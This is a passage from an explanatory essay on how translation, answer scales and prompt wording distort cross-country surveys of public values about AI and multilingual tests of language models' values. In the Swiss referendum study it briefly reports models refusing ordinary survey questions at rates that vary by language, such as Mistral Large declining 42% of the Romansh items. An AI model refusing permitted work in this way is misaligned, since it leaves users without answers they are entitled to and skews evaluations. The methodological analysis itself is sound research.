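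A study should not compare country averages if plausible bias could reverse the direction of the difference, if a reflective scale fails the configural test, or if probes show that many people answered about something else, as some Mexican respondents did when they took "social security" to mean protection from crime. It can still publish each country's answers to each item, with the wording in both languages. If the items are about loyalty, for example, the study should say that the data cannot show which public wants more of it. It should not report "no difference between the countries" either, because the data would not support that comparison.

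## How AI projects that collect public values handle language

AI companies and research groups now ask people in many countries how AI should behave, and some use the answers to change their models. To judge whether answers from different countries are comparable, a reader needs to know which language people read the questions in, whether and how the questions were translated, whether anyone checked that people understood them, and whether anyone tested the answers for comparability.

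The main projects have handled language in quite different ways. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI studied about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to read English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 15,000 people in five countries and Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices between AI responses that developers can use to train models. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations about AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 of its users in 70 languages.

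| Project | Language of the questions | How they got into that language | Main obstacle to comparing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study | English | No translation | People who can't read English are missing |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | Professional translators | People may choose a response for its style |
| Community Alignment | The same five | Professional translators, for the shared prompts | People without any English are missing |
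| Global Dialogues | Several | Automated translation, which people then adapt | Adapting a question can change it |
| Anthropic's interviews | 70 languages | Claude words the questions during the interview | People get different wordings |

### Requiring everyone to read English

In OpenAI's study, each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a chatbot should do. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, using their native language if they preferred. Everyone read the same wording, so translation could not make a response sound warmer in one country than in another.

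Requiring respondents to read English changes who takes the survey. Suppose 20% of people in the invented Country B read English well, and they would average 3.7 on the loyalty item while everyone else would average 3.1. The national average would be 3.2 (0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 3.1), but a survey in English would produce an average of 3.7. Weighting the sample by age and education would correct this only if English readers think like other people of the same age and education. OpenAI acknowledges that its English requirement introduced selection bias.

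Requiring English does not fully remove translation, since many participants will think of the nearest word in their own language when they read "loyal" or "fair". A team can't review these mental translations as it could a translator's work. People may also answer somewhat differently in a second language, as they do with some moral dilemmas.

The explanations could reveal some of these misreadings, as web probing does, if someone who knows each language checks them for misreadings. OpenAI's account of the study mentions no pretest of how people understood the prompts and no comparison of answers by language. This would be a serious gap in a ranking of countries, but OpenAI pooled its participants. It mainly found that they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants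 all read English and about a third lived in the United States, so the figure could be higher or lower among other people. OpenAI then revised parts of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements, without input from the people the study left out.

Answering habits can affect pooled results too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants to build lists of what people want from a response to each prompt. Participants rated criteria such as "stay neutral" from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The average rating helps decide how much a criterion counts, and a shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt. Suppose one participant tends to use the ends of the scale and gives neutrality a 10, while another opposes it just as strongly but avoids the ends and gives it −4. The average is 3, so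 the criterion counts as something people want, although the two participants' views cancel out. If such habits differ between countries, people in some countries will have more influence on the final list.

Hitzig and colleagues also used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory. Some criteria had to be removed, because nobody can score a response against "No resignation form updated". But if people who struggled with the English prompts wrote more of the unclear criteria, this filtering would have removed more of their views. Counting the removed criteria by the writer's native language would show whether this happened.

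### Translating the questions but not the explanations

Community Alignment did the reverse of OpenAI's study by having participants read prompts and responses in their own language but explain their choices in English. Zhang and colleagues had 1,146 English prompts professionally translated into French, Hindi, Italian and Portuguese, and participants also wrote their own prompts. A language model generated the responses. Of the comparisons, 66% are in a language other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM, an earlier dataset with a similar purpose.

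That figure counts comparisons, however, and reveals little about who made them. The task instructions were in English, and the company that recruited the 3,603 participants screened them for some proficiency in it. Explanations had to be in English so that auditors could check their quality in every country. A French participant could choose between responses in French, but someone who spoke only French could not take part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent populations that speak no English, and suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

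They also published a subset of 2,215 participants balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This helps with some imbalances, such as the 69% of Indian participants who were men. It does little about the English requirement, because the subset is not balanced by education and cannot include people who were never recruited.

Writing in English also makes the explanations less useful for finding misunderstandings. An Italian who prefers a response because it is *corretta* might write "correct" or "fair", and an auditor who reads only the English can't tell whether the person meant accuracy or decency. Auditors also dismissed participants whose explanations were repeatedly poor, which may have removed some careful people who write English badly. The project could have let people write explanations in their own language and used machine translation for the audit, with native speakers checking a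 sample. A mistranslated explanation does less harm than a mistranslated question, because the participant has already made the choice.

The prompts that participants wrote themselves make the dataset more useful for training models, because they cover what people ask, but they are less useful for comparing countries. If Brazilians ask about family and French people about work, a difference in the responses they choose may come from the subject. A comparison should use the shared prompts, after someone has checked that people in different countries chose between equivalent responses.

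### The same choices in five countries

The survey of 15,000 people is better suited to comparing countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on characteristics such as age, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four responses to each. Professional translators worked on both the prompts and the responses, and the researchers left out a few prompts that made no sense in other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American university admission test.

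Most of the prompts offered one response at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. On the dimension from traditional to secular values, if a person mentions a loss, one response might appeal to their faith and another might suggest giving it time. Zhang and colleagues scored the traditional response 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular one 1, then averaged each person's choices. They excluded the fourth response, a model's default answer, from the main analysis. As with other forced choices, a habit of agreeing can't raise the scores.

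Before this survey, about 200 people per country took part in an exploratory study. They judged ten sets of responses, described a better response if none suited them, and wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. Researchers then coded the values in what people had written. This preparation, which is more than many surveys get, helped the team choose value dimensions that matter to people, but it does not show that the translated responses had the same tone in Hindi as in English.

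The two main dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the variation between countries. Surprisingly, the five countries in this study looked very similar on them, and people differed mostly within each country. Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the everyday, non-political prompts may be the reason, but they concede that people may also have chosen responses for other reasons, such as clarity or tone. People who picked at random among the three scored responses would average 0.5, the "balanced" score, in every country. With only about seven choices per dimension, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, enough to scatter some of them across the whole chart.

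A good way to test this is to check whether people who choose the traditional response to one prompt also tend to choose it for others. If they do, the choices measure something stable about the person. About 42 of the 60 prompts concern the two main dimensions, so the survey, unlike most consultations, has enough items to test measurement invariance between countries such as Italy and Brazil.

In India, half the participants read the survey in Hindi and half in English, which allows another comparison. They chose the language themselves, so a difference between the two groups could come from education or region as well as from the wording. Randomly assigning a language to participants who could read both would have avoided this problem.

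### Automated translation with human adaptation

Global Dialogues combines automated translation with human adaptation, a compromise between cost and control. This lets people who speak no English take part, and a human editor can catch stilted or overly literal machine phrasing. In the experiment with German and Russian questionnaires, a machine draft that had been fully edited and then reviewed by a team worked about as well as a second human draft. But "adaptation" can range from correcting a machine's grammar to replacing an American example with a local one.

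A reader therefore needs to see what the editors changed. Suppose the machine translates "loyal" as the word for a servant's duty, and the editor for Country B replaces it with the word for "helpful" because that sounds more natural. The new sentence is easy to read and would probably raise the average, but it is about a different quality. Publishing the machine draft next to the final wording would let an analyst find such changes.

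Consultations that let participants vote on one another's written answers have to translate those answers as well as the questions. Human editors can review twenty questions in each language, but not thousands of answers that arrive during a session. A clumsy machine translation of an answer may get fewer votes than the same idea in fluent prose, and the organisers could mistake this for disagreement. They could test for this effect by having people translate a random sample of answers and comparing the votes for the human and machine translations.

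### Interviews that adapt to each person

Anthropic's interviewer asked every user a set of questions about what they wanted from AI and what they feared, and adapted its follow-up questions to the replies. The follow-ups drew out answers that a fixed survey question would have missed. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what this would allow them to do, they talked about spending time with their families.

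Follow-up questions can also clear up a misunderstanding during the interview. If someone in Country B objected to a slavish assistant, the interviewer could ask whether the assistant should side with its user against the company that made it.

But adaptive interviews don't ask everyone the same questions, and even the set questions can vary. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, one participant published an English transcript. Anthropic's report gives one question as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", and 81% of people said yes. In the transcript, the interviewer instead asked the participant to describe a time when AI had felt like such a step, which assumes there had been one. One transcript isn't enough to tell how often this happened, and many people did say AI had not delivered. But if the interviewer used the leading version more often in some languages, the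 share of people counted as satisfied would be higher there for that reason alone.

The interviewer's manner could also vary by language. In separate research, Anthropic found that Claude leans towards caution, rigour and depth in English but towards deference, warmth and brevity in Arabic. If it behaved this way when interviewing, Arabic speakers would have had friendlier and shorter conversations, and might have mentioned fewer worries. This is a guess, but Anthropic could check it by comparing the number and type of follow-up questions in each language. Its earlier trial of the interviewer, with 1,250 professionals, could not show how the tool behaves in 70 languages.

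After the interviews, Claude sorted what people said into categories and rated how positive each person was about AI. Anthropic then compared regions. For example, 17% of people in Western Europe worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia. With about 15,000 and 10,000 interviews in these regions, chance can't explain the gap, but part of it could be an error if Claude classified answers less accurately in some languages. A large gap is much safer to interpret than a small one because it takes a larger classification error to produce it. If 17% of people in both regions worried about surveillance and privacy, Claude would have to miss 59% of the cases in East Asia to produce the published figures, which seems unlikely. Worry about jobs and the economy was 24.6% in North America and 21.9% in East Asia, and missing 11% of the cases in East Asia would be enough to produce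 that gap.

The blogger benn writes in *Compacting* that Anthropic's appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated". For regional comparisons, that validation has to hold in each language. To check this, native speakers could code 200 interviews in each of the ten largest languages, or about 2.5% of the total with 2,000 interviews. This would show where the classifier misses worries or finds ones that nobody expressed.

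benn also reports that the company interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews as spam, unserious or extremely short. Removing more than a quarter of the interviews could change the comparison if short answers are more common in some languages, or among people who type on phones. People with few worries may have had little to say, so the filter could also make a region look more worried than it is.

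A team can keep most of the benefits of adaptive interviews and still get comparable answers by starting with two or three questions in a fixed, reviewed translation and recording the answers before the interviewer improvises. Those first answers would support the comparison between countries, and the rest of the interview would help explain them.

### Turning survey answers into training data

*PLURAL* (2026) turns people's answers to existing surveys into English training data for language models. This saves the cost of a new consultation and could teach models about views that are rare in English text. But a model trained on this data also learns any effects the original translation and answer scale had on the answers.

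In one of its results, a classifier guessed which of five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy, using only the person's survey answers. Random guessing among five equally common countries would be right 20% of the time. The answers therefore carry a lot of information about the country, but this result does not show where that information comes from. Many small effects of wording would be enough to produce it.

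Suppose two countries have identical values, but differences in translation shift the average answer to every item by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers are normally distributed and unrelated to one another, the best possible classifier is right with probability

Φ(d√K / 2)

where d is the size of the shift in standard deviations, K is the number of items, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With one item, the accuracy is Φ(0.125), or 55%, hardly better than tossing a coin. With 100 items it is Φ(1.25), or 89%. (This example has two countries rather than five, and real answers are related to one another, so the match with *PLURAL*'s figure is a coincidence.) The shifts need not even go in the same direction, because the classifier learns the direction for each item separately. A habit of agreeing, or of avoiding the ends of the scale, would help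 it in the same way.

One would therefore expect high accuracy if people in the countries have different values, answered differently worded questions, or use answer scales differently.

Converting the answers into English then makes an artefact harder to notice. Someone in Country B reads the word that suggests a servant and answers 2 because they don't want a slave. The conversion could turn that answer into "I don't think an AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it." A model trained on many such sentences would learn that people in Country B reject loyalty, and might take its users' side less often there. Anyone who inspected the training data would find clear English sentences and no trace of the word that caused the problem. The same could happen with real survey data. The Mexicans who understood "social security" as protection from crime would appear in English as ashamed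 of their country's pensions and benefits.

The usual test of such a model would not detect the error. Developers typically train the model on some respondents' answers and check whether it predicts the answers of the rest. But both groups answered the same translation, so a model that has learned the artefact will predict better than one that has learned what people meant, and developers would take the better predictions as a sign of success.

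Answering habits could have wider effects than a single mistranslated item. If people in Country A tend to agree with any statement, the English data will contain many sentences in which they agree. A model might learn to associate Country A with agreement, even on subjects that the survey never mentioned.

Developers can reduce these risks before training by storing the original question, its language and the answer scale with every English sentence. They can remove an item if interviews or probes show that people misunderstood it, and reserve part of the data for a survey that used a different translation. If random halves of one country's sample have answered two different translations, developers can also train the classifier to predict which version each person read. Any accuracy reliably above 50% on people left out of its training data must come from the wording, since the halves are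 otherwise alike.

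## Asking an AI model the same value question in several languages

A developer can also ask an AI model value questions. In an invented example, a model answers the loyalty item with a 4 in English but a 2 in Country B's language. The polling team had to find bilingual people to learn how language affected the answers. A model can answer in both languages, and the developer can ask it the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time.

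A model's score can change between languages for several reasons. The translation may have changed the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models, gives an example from the official versions of the World Values Survey, where "having casual sex" became sex with frequently changing partners in German and sex outside marriage in Arabic. The format of the prompt can also matter, for instance if the model tends to choose whichever option comes first. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a different answer on a second try. Finally, the rule used to score the replies may give wrong results in one of the languages.

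It can be unclear whose values the model is describing. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4, when asked how important leisure time was in its life, sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. A model that answers as a person in one language and as a machine in another will appear to hold different values in each.

### 5,760 versions of each question

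Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, compared the effect of language with the effect of prompt details that should not matter. They took 24 questions from the European Values Study, which already had human translations in Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Each question has five answer options. They listed the options in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. Across the eight languages, including English, this makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 versions of each question.

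The researchers asked more than 30 models 10 of the questions, and asked the other 14 only of the seven models that had answered most consistently. Even the most consistent of these, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in only 59% of the versions, or 77% after the researchers merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree.

To find out how much of this variation went with language, they calculated the mutual information between the answer *R* and the language *L*:

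I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model agrees in half of all versions and disagrees in the other half, so that H(R) is 1 bit. If it always agrees in four of the languages and always disagrees in the other four, the language determines the answer, so H(R | L) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it agrees in half the versions in every language, knowing the language does not help predict the answer, and the mutual information is 0.

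Averaged over the seven models, knowing the language removed about 0.25 bits of the roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and knowing the order of the options removed 0.24 bits. The labels and the end of the prompt made almost no difference. Labat and colleagues conclude that language is more informative than order because they adjust for the number of orders. Some adjustment is reasonable, since each order covers only 48 versions and can look informative by chance. But their adjusted measure also divides by a term that includes the entropy of the language or order variable itself, which is 3 bits for eight languages and 6.9 bits for 120 orders. This favours language regardless of how the models answer, so it is safer to conclude that language and order mattered about equally. Researchers who use only one order can't tell whether a model takes different positions in two languages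 or just prefers the first option more strongly in one of them.

Language affected the answers mainly on certain questions. The most common answer to whether employers should prefer men to women was "disagree" for every model in every language. When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. Answers also depended heavily on language for questions about needing a job to develop one's talents, having children as a duty to society, and caring for sick parents.

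Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have produced the agreement on discrimination without affecting answers about work and family. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used only one translation per language, so the word for "duty" may be stronger in some languages than in others. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of letting it write a reply. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research in which these two methods disagreed more than half the time for some models. The seven models are from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo families, which date from 2024 and are no longer current.

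### A second translation

Translating a questionnaire a second time can show how much a result depends on the first translation. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times, with every statement in a separate conversation.

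The five models form ten pairs, and four or five of these swapped places in Spanish or French compared with the English ranking, depending on the axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four swaps involved Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English (−4.9) and furthest left in Spanish (−6.6). A small shift was enough to change the order because the models' English economic scores all lay within 1.4 units, and those of the three OpenAI models within 0.07. All five models stayed on the economic left in every language.

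The researchers also checked whether a few unusual statements were responsible for the shifts between languages. They redrew the set of statements at random 10,000 times and recalculated each shift. Of 30 shifts, 13 kept their direction reliably enough to count as robust. They then used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English, and 12 of the 13 shifts remained robust in the same direction. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.7 to 1.2 units. Adding the new shifts to the English scores makes GPT-4o, instead of Mistral Large, the model furthest to the left in Spanish.

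The official translations were therefore not the main cause of the shifts, but wording still mattered a great deal. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded each version by having DeepL translate it into German and back. In English alone, this moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 units, as much as many of the shifts between languages. The replies came from separate sessions, so wording may not be the only reason. With the reworded questionnaires, GPT-3.5's 2.1-unit shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. The models' answers also varied by language on a second political questionnaire, but the shifts did not follow the same pattern.

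None of the five models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 2.5, is current, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Results for an old model don't reliably predict results for its successors. For example, switching from English to French moved GPT-3.5 4.8 units to the right on the economic axis, but moved GPT-4o 0.9 units and GPT-5.2 1.7 units to the left.

### When "yes" contradicts its own sentence

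Many tests have a model begin its reply with "yes" or "no" and score only that word. Huang and colleagues studied how this affects the results, using 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models are newer than those in the other studies and include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The models read up to 105 short stories in which somebody does something more or less wrong, and then judged the act. The researchers varied the form of the question, from a plain "Was what Finn did wrong?" to a negative "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". They also varied whether the model had to write a free sentence, begin with a verdict, begin with "yes" or "no", or choose a letter that stood for a full statement. They asked every question with each of two opposing terms, such as "wrong" and "right".

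They then classified the same replies in two ways. A fixed rule used only the opening word and counted "yes" as affirming the term in the question, while an AI judge read the whole sentence. Among replies that took a clear position, the two methods disagreed on 3.3% after plain questions and 31.3% after negative questions.

The following invented replies to "Do you not agree that an AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it?" show how this happens.

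| Reply | Score from the opening word | Position in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I agree that it should be." | Agrees | Agrees |
| "No, I agree that it should be." | Disagrees | Agrees |
| "No, I don't agree that it should be." | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "Yes, I don't agree that it should be." | Agrees | Disagrees |

Huang and colleagues found all four combinations in real replies to a question of this form. For "Do you not agree?" and similar questions in English, the models' use of "yes" and "no" matched the rule's assumption only 22% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the corresponding French questions.

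Suppose a model opposes loyal assistants in every reply, in both languages, and begins its replies with "yes" and "no" at these average rates. Out of 100 English replies, 78 begin with "yes" and 22 with "no", so the developer using the rule would record 78% support for loyalty. Out of 100 French replies, 22 begin with "oui" and 78 with "non", so the developer would record 22% support. The results would differ by 56 percentage points, although all 200 replies opposed loyal assistants.

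The pattern also depends on the model and on how the question is worded, so a separate rule for each language would not solve the problem. In English, the fixed rule was right 99% of the time after "Don't you think it was wrong?". After "Do you not agree?" and similar questions, it was right between 1% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. People also vary in how they answer negative questions, but Huang and colleagues did not test people on the stories, so they can't say whether the models answer as people would.

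The AI judge also made mistakes. Three judges re-examined a sample of conflicting replies with more effort. They agreed with the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of cases after negative questions, but in only about half after plain questions. Roughly half of the 3.3% therefore reflects errors by the original judge. Native speakers agreed with that judge on 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese, but no native speakers checked the Korean or French replies.

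Plain questions have a smaller problem. If *q*₁ is the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question asks whether it was wrong, and *q*₂ is the share when the question asks whether it was right, then

judgment = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

bias = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

The bias was negative for every model in every language and averaged −0.11, so the models favoured "no". If the true judgment were an even split, for example, 39% of replies would call the act wrong after the first question and 61% after the second. Because the bias varies in size by model and language, a test with only one wording can produce a false difference between languages. Averaging the two wordings removes the bias.

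With these precautions, language mattered less than the choice of model. When the models chose between lettered statements, one model's answers in two languages differed by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two models' answers in the same language differed by 0.15. These differences may be small partly because all the models condemned the worst acts in the stories in every language. A difference of 0.10 could still matter for a given story.

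### Why some studies find few differences

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber and colleagues (2025) tested models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish on 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party. Overall, the models' answers hardly differed between languages, with significant differences on only a few policy issues. For example, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Training models on political preferences in English alone shifted their answers almost equally in all five languages.

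*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports much more varied results from 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Models read the government's short official summary of each proposal in German, French, Italian or Romansh and voted yes or no. A model counted as consistent on a referendum if all its usable answers were the same.

| Model | Consistent across languages | Lowest and highest share of yes votes |
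|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46–48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45–52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54–60% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40–54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54–94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17–82% |

These percentages are hard to compare directly. Grok voted no on most referendums in every language (94%, 83%, 90% and 87%), so even if its votes in the four languages had been unrelated, they would all have matched on about 61% of the referendums. For Qwen, which voted yes about half the time, the same calculation gives 12.5%, so its 83.3% is much better evidence of a stable position. GPT-5.4 may have been consistent because it had memorized the results, since its German votes matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no sign that models did worse on referendums held after their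 release, but could check this for only a few models and referendums.

Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The 82% excludes the 42% of Romansh questions that the model refused to answer. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the share to about 48%, so the result depends on how refusals are scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals also varied by language, from 98% of the questions in German to 54% in Romansh, and Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

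Several features of Weeber and colleagues' design make differences between languages less likely to appear. They compared languages only in the six of their 15 models that passed robustness tests, whereas Barmettler kept models such as Mistral Large. They pooled repeated answers and several wordings of each statement, which partly cancelled out the effects of phrasing. Barmettler used one wording and turned off random sampling, so a model that gives yes a 51% probability always answers yes, and a tiny change in the prompt can turn every answer into no. Weeber and colleagues also looked at overall political positions, in which opposite differences on two issues can cancel out. Their five languages are all widely spoken, unlike Romansh.

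The number of answer options also matters. Weeber and colleagues recorded only agreement or disagreement, so they could not detect a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree", which changes a score on the Political Compass. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) used that questionnaire's official translations in 14 languages, with all four answer options, and found more significant differences between languages in larger models. Smaller models might look stable only because their answers are erratic in every language and average out near the centre. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), models wrote short opinions instead of choosing an option, and their positions still varied systematically with the language.

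Labat and colleagues also selected steady models and still found language-specific answers on some questions, so selection can't be the whole explanation either. Their result is compatible with Weeber and colleagues' if language affects a minority of questions. A study that averages over hundreds of statements will then find almost no difference, while one that concentrates on work and family will find a large one.

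### Changing the language or assigning a nationality

Researchers can also keep the prompt in English and tell the model to answer as a Japanese person, for example. This tests how the model portrays Japanese people, not the position it takes when a user writes in Japanese. Comparing the two methods shows whether changing the language affects answers as much as an explicit instruction does.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* made this comparison for 11 countries, each paired with one language. It used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede that researchers often use in business settings. Each model answered every version up to 12 times. The table shows the standard deviation of the answers across countries divided by their mean, averaged over questions and models.

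| What changed between countries | World Values Survey | Hofstede questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Nationality only, in English | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Language and nationality | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Changing the language therefore had about as much effect as assigning a nationality, and doing both added only a little. In the language-only version, the researchers told the models to answer as a human being, to avoid the confusion over leisure time. The size of these effects does not show how closely the answers matched those of people in each country.

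An earlier experiment by Helwe and colleagues found a much larger effect of language. They gave 15 models the Political Compass in 33 languages, and changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing its assigned nationality. But they used machine translation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, so any translation error counted as an effect of language. Changing the nationality left the statements themselves unchanged. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used official translations where they existed and had native speakers correct the rest, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. It tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

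Giving a model a role can also change how its answers differ between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated their test after giving the models Argentine political identities. Qwen 2.5, which had shown no robust shift between languages without a role, now showed several, while Mistral Large's robust shifts did not reappear. Developers therefore cannot rely on tests without a role to predict how a model will behave in a product that assigns one.

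### A protocol for the loyalty item

The invented model answered 4 in English and 2 in Country B's language. To find out why, the developer should first decide whether the model should answer as an AI or as a person, and state this in the prompt in both languages. The question should contain no negative. The developer can then test each possible cause while holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | What to do | What to compare |
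|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the identical prompt 20 times at the setting that users get | The spread of answers to one prompt |
| Prompt format | Rotate the list of options so that each appears once in every position | The average for each order, within each language |
| Translation | Use two independent, reviewed translations, and reword the English too | The versions within each language |
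| Reading rule | Score the same replies by the rule and by a native speaker who reads the whole reply | The share of conflicts in each language |
| Model | Give the same prompts to other models and to each new version | The gap that remains between languages |

Rotation needs only five orders instead of 120. Labat and colleagues' results suggest that letters, numbers and spaces can stay fixed, at least for models like theirs. With two languages, two wordings in each, five orders and 20 repetitions, the test takes 400 replies. The developer should also run the reversed item about staying neutral, to check whether the model tends to agree with any statement. This doubles the total to 800.

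Repeating the question deals only with random sampling and can't reveal a mistranslation. Reading the replies twice matters most if the model answers in sentences, but a number can also mislead, for instance if the model reverses the scale in one language. The developer should also report refusals separately for each language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4, when told to answer as a human being, gave a usable answer 92% of the time in Japanese but only 36% in Persian.

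Suppose the test produces these invented averages, each from 100 replies.

| Version of the loyalty item | Average |
|---|---|
| English, original wording | 4.0 |
| English, reworded | 3.7 |
| Country B, dictionary word for "loyal" | 2.1 |
| Country B, "stand faithfully by" | 3.4 |

The translation with the dictionary word, which suggests a servant, differs from the original English by 1.9 points. The other translation differs by 0.6 from the original English and by 0.3 from the reworded English. If the answers to each version have a standard deviation of 0.8, random sampling would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.2 points, so some difference probably remains. But the two English wordings also differ by 0.3, so the developer can't yet attribute the remaining gap to the model's position on loyalty. To do that, the developer needs more wordings in each language and the items on keeping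 secrets and taking the user's side, rather than more replies to these four versions.

If the gap persists across wordings and items, the model really does answer differently in the two languages, but that may not be a fault. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals whether models should answer medical questions the same way in every language. The medical professionals disagreed among themselves, as did the language-technology researchers. The developer should at least decide whether the answers should match before training the model to give the same answer in every language, and should repeat the whole test afterwards.

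## Comparing a model's answers with a country's survey results

The invented model averaged 4.0 on the English loyalty item, and people in Country A averaged 3.9. A developer could easily conclude that the model shares Country A's view of loyalty. Many studies make this comparison with real surveys and report which country a model most resembles. They assume that the survey is comparable across countries, that its items measure the same thing in a model as in people, and that the result doesn't depend on the prompt.

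### From survey answers to a distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. They recorded the probability *p* that a model from Anthropic gave to each option, and the share *q* of people in each country who chose it. The similarity on a question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

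D = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)), where m = (p + q)/2

D is 0 if the model and the country have the same distribution of answers, and 1 if they have no option in common. On average across the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the model's answers moved towards the Russian results but sometimes overshot them. The model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, an answer that about 31% of Russians chose.

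Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in final form in 2024, placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. This map reduces a country's average answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, to two coordinates. One runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues told five GPT models to answer as an average human being, in up to ten wordings, and calculated their coordinates in the same way. The distance between a model and a country is then the length of a straight line on the map:

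d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

GPT-4o's ordinary answers were 0.20 units from the Finnish average and 4.10 from the Jordanian average. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. Answering as a Jordanian reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36, but answering as a Finn increased its distance from Finland to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to open-weight models and still finds countries for which it fails.

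A model at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's average is probably closer to it than most individual Finns are, since people in any country disagree. The map discards most of the detail in the ten answers, so a model could have the same position as Finland on the map while differing from Finns on several questions.

The result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose half the people in a country answer the loyalty item with 1 and half with 5, while a model always answers 3. A measure based on averages shows a perfect match, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1, the worst possible score. Measures also disagree on real data, though less dramatically. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey data using squared differences between averages and a measure of how differently the answers were spread. Across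 all the tests, the two measures correlated at only 0.47.

### Errors in the country's own average

Any error in a country's average distorts the model's measured distance from that country. Suppose a model averages 3.6 on the loyalty item, halfway between Country A (3.9) and Country B (3.3). If the translation lowered Country B's answers by 0.2, its average should have been 3.5, which would put the model closer to Country B. The World Values Survey supplies much of the data for these comparisons, and researchers still dispute whether its measure of emancipative values is comparable across countries.

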